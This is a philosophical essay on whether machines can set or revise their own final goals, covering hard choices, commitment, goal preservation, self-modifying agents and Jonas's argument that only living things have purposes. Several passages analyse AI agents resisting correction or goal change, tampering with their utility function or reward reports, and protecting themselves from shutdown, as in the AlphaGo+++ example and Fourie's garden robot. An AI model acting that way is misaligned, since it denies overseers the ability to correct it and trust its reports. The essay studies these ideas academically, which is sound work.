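Wang distinguishes two problems that Goodman and Chang tend to treat as one. The *Identification Problem* is that current AI agents can't tell when a choice is hard. The *Resolution Problem* is that they couldn't resolve a hard choice even if they recognised one.

The first problem arises because engineers design these agents to find the best option. One method adds up weighted scores for each objective, which always yields a winner or a tie. Another method lists every option that no rival beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Wang shows that a choice between options on this list need not be hard. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, because the cake scores higher for pleasure, but nobody would find it hard to choose between them. The list may also contain options that are exactly equal.

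A language model can say that a choice is hard and explain why, but Wang argues that it is predicting text and has no stake in the options, so its answer is advice rather than a choice of its own. Some people do treat language models as decision-makers, but Wang finds no study showing that the models can distinguish hard choices from ties.

Wang's solution is to give an agent several reward functions that weigh the same objectives slightly differently, and to treat a choice as easy only if they all agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person in two minds to a jury. Two jurors can reproduce Maya's predicament. Suppose juror A gives excitement 60 per cent of the weight and security 40 per cent, while juror B does the reverse.

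| Career | Excitement | Security | Juror A's total | Juror B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Law | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law with a small raise | 4 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Law with a huge raise | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

Juror A prefers philosophy to law and juror B prefers law to philosophy, so the program marks the choice as hard. Both jurors prefer law with the small raise to law without it, but they disagree about whether it is better than philosophy. Only the huge raise makes both prefer law to philosophy. The program therefore passes the small-improvement test. It also partly answers Laitinen and Sahlgren, who worry that a machine could learn about parity only from vast amounts of data about pairs of options. Here two sets of weights produce the pattern, though somebody has to decide which weights are reasonable.

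Wang's proposal is conceptual and untested. Chang might also object to it because it assumes that each juror trades excitement against security at an exact rate, and she doubts that such rates exist. Still, if the proposal works, the ability to recognise hard choices doesn't separate people from machines.

### Breaking a tie and sticking to it

Now suppose that when its jurors disagree, the program dismisses one at random and follows the other from then on. If juror A remains, the program chooses philosophy and continues to favour excitement over security in later choices. Philosophy is now better than law by the program's own standard, which wasn't true before. Maya's commitment seems to have had much the same effect on her.

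Wang wouldn't accept that the program has resolved anything. Dropping the jury is easy, as Wang points out, and so is tossing a coin. To *resolve* a hard choice, an agent has to form a preference through deliberation that changes the agent. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent change its objectives as people change theirs. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but under a higher-level procedure that people designed for their own purposes. Wang takes this as a fact about current technology and doesn't claim to prove it. Wang also thinks it is too early to conclude that machines could never change their objectives as people do.

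Appealing to deliberation helps Chang less, because by the time Maya commits, she has already weighed her given reasons and found that they don't favour either career. If those reasons don't guide her to choose excitement over security, her commitment looks as arbitrary as the program's choice of juror. Chang would say that Maya puts her whole self behind excitement, while the program has only changed a setting. Most people would agree, but that may be because excitement matters to Maya and nothing matters to the program. Nothing seemed to matter to the program that took up sorting stamps either. The difference would then be whether an agent cares about anything, and we wouldn't need the power to create reasons to explain it.

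### Does a robot have the authority?

Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that a robot's choice could create a reason. They regard commitments as an exercise of *normative power*, people's authority to change what they or others ought to do. For example, the person chairing a meeting can close it by declaring it closed, but a visitor cannot. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others ought to respect.

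They also argue that designers can't make the commitment for a machine. If engineers program a delivery robot always to prefer route P to route R, it never faces a hard choice between them, because its settings make P better. But it may still face a hard choice between P and a slightly improved version of R, where neither is better. Designers also can't exercise a power that belongs to someone else, just as one person can't make a committee's decision before the committee has met. Someone who rigs a voting machine has power over the election without exercising the power to vote. The robot could stop and phone its user whenever a choice was hard, but then it would no longer be fully autonomous.

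These arguments work well against designers who claim to have settled a hard choice in advance. Laitinen and Sahlgren say much less to support the claim that the robot itself has no will. The chair of a meeting has her authority because other people recognise it, and people could choose to recognise a machine's decisions as they already recognise those of companies. That would make the machine's decisions binding on others, but it wouldn't show that the machine had set itself an end. Commitments in Chang's sense don't depend on anyone's recognition, so the comparison with a chair doesn't show who can make them. Laitinen and Sahlgren also point out that human commitments leave new hard choices behind, just as programmed ones do.

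### Telling commitment from drift

Imagine two lawyers who work the same hours and win the same number of cases. One committed herself to the law, while the other drifted into it. Wang notes that choices alone don't reveal whether a person preferred an option from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after deliberating. Watching the lawyers over time might help tell them apart, since the drifter may be quicker to leave if she is offered a university job. But habit could keep the drifter in law, and on Chang's account the committed lawyer may withdraw her commitment whenever she can no longer stand behind it.

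Chang could insist that there is a fact about which lawyer committed herself even if nobody can detect it. She mentions studies in which people's brains behaved differently when they followed external reasons than when they chose by some internal state, such as willing. Such studies might eventually help to tell the lawyers apart, but they wouldn't show what to look for in a machine that has no brain. We therefore need better evidence than a machine's behaviour to say whether it has committed itself to an option or merely picked it.

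Fleig-Goldstein thinks a suitable test of behaviour could provide the evidence. The test is for *meta-reflection*, the capacity to keep doing as well as possible at a goal, given one's limits, when those limits change. A chess program that can look five moves ahead may have an excellent rule for choosing moves, but if we give it enough memory to look fifty moves ahead, that rule may no longer be the best one available. A program with meta-reflection would detect this and switch to a better rule. Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a *normative commitment*, the kind that would allow us to hold a system to account. An experimenter could test for meta-reflection without first finding beliefs or desires inside the machine, much as a memory test shows that someone can remember without showing where in the brain the memory is.

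The test also measures how strong a commitment is. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, while another gives in only after days of starvation on a desert island. The second is more committed if everything that would make her give in would also make the first give in, but not vice versa. The test can also distinguish between two people who would both eat meat on the island, if one thinks it is wrong and the other thinks survival is a fair exception. Training in self-control might stop the one who thinks it is wrong, but it would make no difference to the other.

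Frankfurt's addicts make it doubtful that meta-reflection is sufficient for setting an end. When the unwilling addict runs out of money, he borrows some, and when the police arrest his dealer, he finds another. Because he keeps adjusting his methods to get the drug, he counts as committed to getting it by this test, even though he wants to be free of it. His commitment is limited, since more self-control would make him stop. The wanton would count as even more committed, since more self-control wouldn't change what he did, yet he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

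Fleig-Goldstein's test also begins with a goal that the experimenter has specified, so it can show how firmly a system holds to a goal, but not whether the system set that goal. The man who vowed at twenty to win back his father's farm did set his own end. If he found a cheaper scheme each time his savings shrank, he would do well on the test both at thirty, when he could still change his mind, and at sixty, when he no longer could.

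## Would a rational machine ever change its final goal?

The man who vowed to win back his father's farm could no longer revise his plan. Many writers on AI risk think that a highly rational machine would be able to change its final goal but would never choose to.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost every goal-seeking system would protect its utility function from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains why. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This tendency is known as goal preservation. The agent will still change its sub-goals when it learns something new, because that helps it achieve its final goals. Goal preservation would give premise 3 some support. A more intelligent machine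 would have no more reason to change its final goal, and it would be better at keeping it.

### Trees and footpaths

Imagine a machine that looks after a valley and has the final goal of planting as many trees as possible. An engineer offers to replace this goal with another, which is to build as many kilometres of footpath as possible. The machine predicts what would happen in each case:

| | Trees planted | Footpath built |
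|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 1,000 | 10 km |
| Adopt the new goal | 50 | 200 km |

The machine's present goal gives it one point for each tree and nothing for footpaths. Keeping that goal therefore scores 1,000 and adopting the new one scores 50, so the machine turns the offer down. It can predict that after the change it would count 200 kilometres of footpath as a great success, but its present goal gives that no points.

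If the engineer had made the change without asking, the machine would now score outcomes by footpaths. It would refuse to change back, because keeping the new goal would score 200 and changing back would score 10. An agent that scores the future by its present goal will usually do best by keeping that goal, whatever it is, so the calculation doesn't show that trees are better than footpaths.

There are exceptions. The machine would accept the change if the engineer promised to plant 2,000 trees herself in return, because accepting would then score 2,050. Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent has a reason to change its final goal. Others may care what its goals are and reward it for changing them, or refuse to deal with it unless they can see that it values keeping its word for its own sake. An agent might also delete part of its goal to save memory. The tree-planter, for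 example, could delete a long rule about palms if palms hardly ever grew in its valley. Or an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

In all these cases the agent still decides by its present goals but can end up with a new final goal. So even under the strict calculation, a machine can choose a final goal in roughly the way Schmidtz's teenager Kate chose surgery.

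### Three ways to value the future

The example assumed that the tree-planter would score both futures by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied what happens without that assumption. They imagine a program that plays chess by typing its moves and earns a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1.

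To see whether it would type the command, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let γ be 0.9 from one game to the next. If the program wins 60 per cent of its games, its future is worth

0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 × 10 = 6

After the command it would have no reason to play well, so let us say that it would win only 5 per cent. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent might value its future:

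- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts how it would behave after the change.

| Agent | Leaves its goal alone | Types the command |
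|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, and might then aim only to survive so that it can keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it might wreck the goal by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, it will act just as well by its original utility function after any change it makes to itself. It might still rewrite its code to run faster. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program so that the program reports false wins.

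Unlike the ignorant agent, the hedonistic agent can have foresight. Everitt and colleagues note that their result also holds when it correctly predicts how it will act after the change. Such an agent differs from the realistic agent only in the standard it uses to judge the future, and it would not learn which standard to use by becoming more intelligent. Whether an agent preserves its goal therefore depends on how it values its future as well as on how intelligent it is.

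A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong goal. If they meant it to learn its goal by altering its utility function, it will have an incentive to stop learning. Russell's gardening robot avoids this problem because learning changes only its estimate of what its owner prefers.

### What counts as a tree?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls the case for goal preservation the "finality argument". In *Fully Autonomous AI*, he gives a second version of it, in which an agent would need a higher goal to justify replacing its final goal, and by definition it has none. He argues that a machine could nevertheless, in principle, have "full autonomy", the ability to decide for itself what its goal will be. He doesn't claim that engineers already know how to build such a machine.

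Totschnig begins with two objections to the finality argument that he thinks are inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their final goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family, so perhaps a machine could too. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences, and that they never had a single final goal to change. The second objection is that reconsidering one's goals seems intelligent. Defenders answer that this mistakes a human habit for a feature of intelligence in general.

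His main objection is that the finality argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its picture of the world. It goes as follows:

1. An agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world.
2. A general intelligence revises that picture as it learns.
3. So its understanding of the goal may change too, even if the wording stays the same.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that turns the whole universe into paper clips. Totschnig takes up the philosopher Steve Petersen's question of whether the things it makes are still paper clips once it has used up all the paper and everyone who might want to clip it. The machine's designers could try to avoid this question by specifying a paper clip's shape and size in metres. But the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, and physicists might revise the theories behind those terms.

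Older science shows how this could happen. Chemists once thought that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned. If an engineer of that time had told a machine to keep phlogiston out of a warehouse, and the machine had then discovered oxygen, it could have concluded that its goal made no sense. Or it could have tried to prevent fires, because the engineer would have asked for that if he had known that phlogiston didn't exist.

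The tree-planter could face a similar choice. It might learn that botanists don't treat trees as a single natural group, and then have to decide whether giant bamboo, which is a grass, counts as a tree. If it could plant 1,000 oaks or 5,000 bamboos, the bamboos would score 5,000 on one reading of its goal and zero on the other. The calculation behind goal preservation, which compares options by their scores on the present goal, can't settle which reading is right, because the machine has to choose a reading before it can calculate the scores.

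Bostrom accepts that an agent might restate its goal when its view of what exists changes, to preserve the old goal. A defender can add that the goal is still "plant trees". Totschnig replies that nobody can predict what a superhuman machine will take such words to mean, and that its reinterpretation amounts, for all practical purposes, to full autonomy. But a machine can be unpredictable without being autonomous. Russell's robot might reach a surprising conclusion about what its owner wants, and her preferences would still determine whether it was right. The bamboo case is more like that of the father in Richardson's example, who had to decide what fairness to his daughters required. If nothing in the machine's original goal settles the matter, the machine has to make the goal more definite, which it can do without "changing its goal" in the sense that the finality argument rules out.

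Totschnig makes a further argument that he considers incontrovertible. A general intelligence, he argues, would understand that a goal has a claim on an agent only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. He argues that this holds whether values come from the world, reason, an agent's evolution or its own will.

This argument is easier to resist. An anthropologist can understand why villagers treat a rock as sacred without treating it as sacred herself. The tree-planting machine might likewise understand what people mean by a valid goal and keep planting trees. To change its goal, it would have to care whether that goal was valid. If it already cared, planting trees was never its only final goal. If it came to care later, Totschnig needs to explain how, and understanding alone doesn't seem to be enough.

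### Machines that don't maximise

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) agrees that machines may change their goals but gives more practical reasons. No machine can predict the world perfectly, because a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world. The tree-planter might install an update to improve its digging without foreseeing that the update would overwrite its goal. A machine also can't compare every possible action in a reasonable time, so it may settle for one that is good enough. It may also prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score. If it chooses in these ways, we can't assume that it would never choose to alter its utility function.

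Some AI programs don't maximise anything. Dennis points out that in one tradition of AI research a goal is a state of the world to bring about, so a machine might aim to make enough paper clips rather than as many as possible. Such a machine need not have a single final goal, although researchers haven't agreed on how it could add goals of its own.

A machine doesn't set an end when an update accidentally overwrites its goal, just as a person doesn't when a head injury changes their character. But if Dennis is right, machines that use shortcuts might sometimes change their goals deliberately, and the finality argument doesn't rule that out.

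Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about whether autonomy requires a change of final goal. She imagines a machine whose highest goal is always to serve humanity. It makes paper clips while people need them, then switches to something else. Many people would call this machine fully autonomous, and Dennis thinks it isn't obvious that they would be wrong. If everyone's final end is happiness, people also have a highest goal that never changes, and we don't usually conclude that they lack autonomy. But a person can value a friendship for itself as part of a happy life, whereas Dennis's machine makes paper clips only as a means of serving humanity. The comparison would be closer if the machine came to value some of its projects for themselves.

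Pär Segerdahl raises a different objection on Uppsala University's The Ethics Blog. He agrees with Totschnig that the paper-clip stories wrongly picture future AI as a more powerful version of a single-purpose program. But he thinks Totschnig replaces that picture with our image of ourselves, as people who think critically about our goals and revise them when we learn more. Segerdahl admits that his impression of the debate may be mistaken. His objection counts against Totschnig's confidence that any general AI would assess its goals in this way, but it counts less against the claim that a machine could, since one machine that resembled us in this respect would make that true.

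### Thinking about the goal itself

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also doubt that a general intelligence would leave its goal unexamined. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Writers on AI risk combine this thesis with the claim that a superintelligent machine would escape human control. Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. To escape our control, a machine would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Generally intelligent agents can reflect on their goals, as people do.

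Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. According to those who fear such machines, it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that it might win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Yet it supposedly couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. In *Minds Engineered Not to Mind*, an online essay developed with help from the AI model Claude, the philosopher Doug Smith argues that an agent already judges its options by a standard, and that judging the standard is the same operation applied to a different object. A good doctor, for example, will question whether a patient needs the procedure he came in for.

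Defenders of Bostrom can reply that AlphaGo+++ can have any thought. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, and allows that a highly intelligent agent might not be fully rational. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. In the same way, AlphaGo+++ could ask whether anything matters more than Go, work out what people would say, and go back to playing because nothing matters more by its own standard.

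Müller and Cannon consider this possibility and question whether an agent could have moral insight without any motivation to act on it. Some philosophers, including Kant, think that anyone who really knows that an action is right has some motive to do it. Bostrom's position could still hold if they are right, because the program might have a stronger desire that overrode the motive, or it might be superb at planning but lack whatever ability moral insight requires.

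The examples on the other side are also weaker than they look. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general gives up only a means to her end. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, but he may have wanted them both to enjoy the game all along. Smith's doctor questions the procedure because she wants the patient to be healthy. In each case the person judges a narrow aim by a wider one, which doesn't explain how anyone could judge the widest. Richardson's father could do so because he had several final ends and could judge each by the others. AlphaGo+++ has difficulty because it has only one final goal, but a designer could give a machine several.

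### The pill

The same calculation applies to people. Consider a father whose doctor offers him a pill that would make him stop caring about his son and care only about model railways. The pill is safe, and he would be delighted with his new life. He might score the two futures out of 100 as follows:

| | By what he cares about now | By what he would care about after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | 80 | 20 |
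| Take the pill | 5 | 95 |

Judged by what he cares about now, refusing scores 80 and taking the pill scores 5, so he refuses. The 95 measures how much he would enjoy a life in which he had abandoned his son, so it doesn't tempt him. A hedonistic agent would compare 80 with 95 and take the pill. Most fathers would presumably refuse, reasoning as the tree-planter did.

People would accept some other pills. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would gladly take one that removed his craving, and Katsafanas might have taken one that made him enjoy running. These choices fit Bostrom's exception for agents that have goals about their own goals.

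Bostrom also discusses someone who decides to have a child. She may not like children much, but she expects to love this one for its own sake. Judging by what she cares about now, she might score a life with a child at 50 and a life without one at 70, yet have the child anyway. Bostrom suggests that she might want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or want the experience of being a parent, or have goals that conflict. If so, the scores left something out, as they probably would for many parents. But if we add another wish whenever a choice doesn't fit the scores, we can make the calculation fit anyone's choices.

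People also let their values drift. A law student who plans to defend poor tenants would refuse a pill that made her care only about corporate tax, but she might take a job at a tax firm and, after twenty years, care about little else. Bostrom suggests that people often accept drift because they don't know exactly what their final goals are. An agent that knew its goals perfectly and foresaw how the job would change them would have the same reason to refuse the job as to refuse the pill.

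### People, machines and ideal maximisers

The argument for goal preservation is about an ideal maximiser, an agent that has one definite utility function, judges the future by it, foresees what would happen if it changed, and always picks the option with the highest score. Such an agent, human or machine, would keep its final goal unless changing the goal served that goal better. An agent without these features might change its goal, whether it is a tax lawyer, a hedonistic chess program or one of Dennis's machines that settle for good enough.

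One might argue that machines differ from humans because they will become ideal maximisers as they improve. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to behave as economists think rational agents should. If he is right, a machine's goal would become more fixed as the machine became more competent. But a person who could edit her own mind would have the same reasons to make these changes, and those reasons may not be very strong. Bostrom notes that a clever bookmaker can take money from an agent with inconsistent beliefs, but that the agent loses little if it never meets such a bookmaker or never bets. Inconsistent goals might likewise do an agent little harm.

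Using goal preservation to prove a difference in kind raises a further problem. If changing a final goal is irrational, then people who revise their ends do so because they are badly programmed, as Totschnig's opponents say, and the revision claim describes a human defect rather than a human power. Anyone who thinks people can revise their final ends for good reasons has to deny that the calculation covers all rational thought about ends. They then can't use the calculation to show that a rational machine would never revise its final goal.

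## Do only living things have purposes of their own?

The program that took up sorting stamps stuck to its project, but the stamps didn't matter to it. In his 1953 essay "A Critique of Cybernetics", the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that only living things have purposes of their own, because only they have needs. That would explain cases like this one. On his view, a machine could become more skilful without coming any closer to having a purpose of its own, since skill doesn't create needs. A defender of premise 3 needs a reason of this kind.

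### The torpedo

Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, grew partly out of *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), who wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper came out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. If a plane flies at 100 metres a second and a shell takes ten seconds to reach it, the gunners have to aim a kilometre ahead. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and a goal.

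The paper considers only what goes into an object and what comes out. Behaviour counts as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at some final condition, such as a hand reaching a glass. A clock has no purpose by this test, because its hands go round in an orderly way without heading for any final position. A gun has none either, since someone can fire it at random. But a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is "intrinsically purposeful".

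The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that signals from the target correct its course. If it is 10 metres too far left and each correction removes half the error, the error shrinks to 5 metres, then 2.5, and the torpedo settles on its target. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings 15 metres to the right, then 22.5 to the left, and misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed that people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, fail in much the same way. When a doctor asks such a patient to drink from a glass, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and he spills the water.

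Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded from comparisons like this that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and organisms. They allowed that somebody might still find a quality unique to one group, but said none had appeared "so far".

Their definition fits some human purposes badly. A man can spend all morning looking for a letter that his wife has already burned, though the letter sends him no signals. An engineer could solve this problem by building a machine that compares its surroundings with a stored description of what it is looking for. Jonas's objection is harder to answer because it would apply to that machine too.

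### Whose goal?

Jonas replied that the patient who spills the water misses his own goal, whereas the machine that misses its target misses ours. This contrast doesn't prove much by itself, though most people would accept it, because anyone who thinks the torpedo has a goal will say that it missed its own goal too. "His own" also can't mean that the patient came up with the goal, because he was doing what the doctor asked. Jonas has to explain what made drinking the patient's own goal once the patient had agreed to it.

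He also asks us to imagine a torpedo with a human pilot. The pilot wants to hit the ship, but we wouldn't say that the torpedo does. If a steering mechanism replaces the pilot, the only part that had a purpose is gone, so it would be odd if the whole thing acquired one as a result. The argument shows that something can do a pilot's job without having a pilot's purposes. It doesn't show that a whole can have a purpose only if one of its parts does, since the patient wants a drink even though no single nerve cell does.

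Jonas argued that cybernetics confuses *serving* a purpose with *having* one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose but has none of its own. Rosenblueth and his colleagues had drawn a similar line when they excluded the gun, but they counted the torpedo as having a purpose, while Jonas thought it only served one.

The distinction between having purposes of one's own and serving someone else's is a good one, but the same thing can do both. A sheepdog serves the farmer's purpose when she brings in the flock, and she also wants her dinner. So we can't show that a machine has no purposes of its own merely by pointing out that it serves ours.

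### Need

Jonas's positive account starts from how organisms feed. A car burns petrol, but the petrol doesn't become part of the car, and the engine is the same metal whether or not it is running. A mouse continually rebuilds its body out of what it eats and breathes. If it stopped for good, it would die, so it exists only by continuing to do something it can fail at.

According to Jonas, the mouse has goals because it has to renew itself. It needs things from outside to do so, which makes cheese something to reach and a cat something to escape. Animals often have to travel to get what they need, and hunger and fear keep them going. Jonas thought cybernetics had described the animal's senses and movements but left out the concern that connects them.

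He can now explain why the water was the patient's goal. The patient needs water to live, whereas a torpedo gains nothing by hitting its target and is destroyed when it does. This difference doesn't depend on how well either of them steers.

### Cells and language models

Later writers turned Jonas's idea into a theory of life and mind. *Enactive* theories, which Francisco Varela and others developed from the early 1990s, hold that thinking and acting can't be separated from the activity of a body that maintains itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree, but think enactivists have often been vague about the internal organisation this requires.

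In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) try to describe that organisation. A cell contains enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions, and some of those reactions help to make new enzymes. Every working part of the cell depends on other parts to produce it and helps to produce others. Biologists call this *organisational closure*. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own wick. On this account, machines have only the purposes that people give them, while an organism's most basic goal is to go on producing itself. That goal gives it a minimal standard of right and wrong: "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive".

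Jaeger and his co-authors go further and argue that agency is not a form of computation. A program works in what they call a small world, where somebody has already defined every problem, while an organism lives in a large one and has to work out for itself what is relevant. They also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an algorithm can approximate a living thing but never capture it completely, because a living thing's parts produce and define one another. They extend their conclusion to future systems in the subtitle of *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), where they write that artificial "agents" are not proper agents "and won't be".

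Rosen's claim is controversial, but even if we accept it, the conclusion about machines needs another step. The claim is about how completely an algorithm can represent an organism. A machine might have ends of its own without being a complete copy of any organism, unless having ends requires what the copy leaves out. The conclusion also depends on what counts as a machine. Jaeger and colleagues treat machines as physical implementations of algorithms, so a cell that chemists assembled in a laboratory wouldn't be one.

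In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a related account to ChatGPT. They set three conditions for being an agent, and their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

| Condition | Bacterium | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| *Individuality:* it produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings | It makes its own contents and membrane | People build it and keep it running |
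| *Normativity:* its own survival makes some things good or bad for it | Sugar feeds it and poison destroys it | Designers choose the measure of error that training reduces |
| *Interactional asymmetry:* it is the source of what it does | It swims up the gradient | It responds to prompts |

The last condition separates acting from merely getting what one needs. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits but hasn't acted.

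It is also the condition that depends most on how developers build their products. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that letting a model write plans, use tools and prompt itself brings it closer to meeting the condition. Some of their evidence about norms is open to a similar doubt. They argue that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but they also report that developers now often build self-checking into models. Their stronger point is that a wrong answer leaves a model no worse off, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve. Further training may change the model, but the change can harm it only if something is already good for it.

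### Beds and oak trees

The contrast between organisms and artefacts is much older than the theory of metabolism and goes back to Aristotle's *Physics*. Aristotle held that a natural thing has a source of change and rest within itself, as an oak does when it grows and produces acorns. A bed has no such source. It can burn, but it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Its purpose, to be slept on, comes from the people who make and use it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, follows the contrast's influence through the twentieth century.

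Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats advanced AI systems as complicated artefacts in this sense, with ends imposed on them by training, design and use. Fourie then uses Aristotle to explain why such a system might still seem to want to survive. Aristotle said that a house requires bricks by *hypothetical necessity*, meaning that the bricks are necessary only if there is to be a house. In the same way, a robot whose job is to water a garden for a month has to stay switched on that long, even if nobody told it to protect its battery.

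This is a useful reply to anyone who concludes that a machine has a need like the mouse's because it resists being switched off. The robot's survival is a means to watering the garden, whereas the mouse doesn't stay alive in order to get some job done. If the robot's job took only an hour, most of its reason to protect itself would disappear, which is why Fourie suggests shortening how far ahead such systems plan.

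Fourie says that not every apparent drive has this explanation. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, an AI system might do something that looks purposeful because its training, a user's request and where it is running happen to combine in a way nobody foresaw.

All this shows how a machine behaves if its ends are imposed, but not that they must be, because Fourie begins by classing AI systems as artefacts. People can also impose a purpose on something that already has its own. Farmers have bred dairy cows to give far more milk than a calf could drink, so a cow's udder is partly a human product, but the cow still grazes because she is hungry.

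### A machine that maintains itself

One objection to Jonas is that engineers could build a machine with needs. A robot vacuum already returns to its charger when its battery runs low.

An active animal builds and repairs itself, whereas a vacuum cleaner's parts come from a factory. This distinguishes them better than whether they can restart after shutting down. Jonas could say that the vacuum cleaner doesn't really need to recharge, because its owner can charge it months after it runs flat and it will work as well as before, whereas a dead mouse can't be revived. But the tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, almost completely stop its metabolism, and revive years later when it gets wet.

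A hypothetical robot might dig up ore and make its own spare parts, as well as the tools that make those parts. Its joints might wear out so quickly that it would fall apart within a week if it stopped replacing them. This robot would seem to have organisational closure, and its existence would be as precarious as a mouse's. Nobody can build one yet, and López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that researchers can't yet build even a fully autonomous cell from scratch. But they also think that internal purpose alone is not enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

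In reply to this objection, Popa allows that animals can have survival and reproduction as goals, even if they can't represent them. But she argues that if scientists made artificial creatures that could reproduce, the scientists' goals would still explain the creatures' offspring and behaviour. For example, the scientists might have let them breed because that was cheaper than making each generation from scratch.

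We would have to mention the scientists to explain why the creatures existed, just as we have to mention farmers to explain why dairy cows exist, but that doesn't make the cow's hunger the farmer's. Popa's reply confuses serving a purpose with having one, which Jonas told us to keep apart. A creature that serves a research project may also have purposes of its own.

A follower of Jonas might instead say that the robot's needs aren't genuine, because an engineer arranged for its joints to wear out. Jaeger and colleagues warn that designers can impose a motivation from outside that only mimics a real one. For example, if a programmer deletes a chess program whenever it loses three games in a row, the program is at risk only because of a rule that has nothing to do with how it is made. But the robot, like the mouse, falls apart because of what it is made of, and it would still do so if the engineer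 died and everyone forgot why she had built it.

The remaining option is to accept that the robot is alive. That keeps Jonas's claim that only living things have purposes of their own, but it means admitting that people might manufacture a living thing. Rosenblueth and colleagues foresaw this in 1943, when they wrote that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, which might come from a laboratory. If the robot is alive, premise 3 holds up fairly well, because a chess program wouldn't acquire needs by playing better chess. The robot acquired them because it had a different kind of body, and it didn't need to be clever.

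### Dying for something

Need also seems unable to explain some of the ends people care about most. A prisoner might go on hunger strike to get her friends released, and stay hungry until she dies. If all our ends derived from the need to stay alive, we would expect her to eat.

Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people maintain more than their bodies. A person is also a network of habits, and each time she acts on a habit she strengthens it. This network is a second self that can survive or fall apart, and it sets its own standards. In their example, a philosopher struggles to write a sentence correctly. He has no biological need to get it right, but it matters to him because he thinks of himself as a philosopher. The prisoner might then be sacrificing her body to preserve herself as a loyal friend.

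But the prisoner wants her friends to be free, which is not the same as wanting to remain loyal. If she could free them by doing something that made her a coward for the rest of her life, she might well do it. The answer also makes it easier to argue that machines could have purposes of their own. If the self that gives rise to these ends is a network of habits, it isn't clear why only something with a metabolism could have such a self. A follower of Jonas would have to show that habits can't matter to anything unless a living body underlies them.

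He would do better to say that need explains how we come to have ends at all, not what all of them are for. A baby begins by wanting milk and warmth, becomes attached to the people who provide them, and may one day die for one of them. Schmidtz described the wish to survive as a launching pad that the rocket leaves behind. This view is consistent with the case of the hunger striker, and it plausibly explains how animals like us came to care about things. It is much weaker as an account of what caring requires, because even if our ends started from need, something else might also be able to start them.

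### What bacteria can't do

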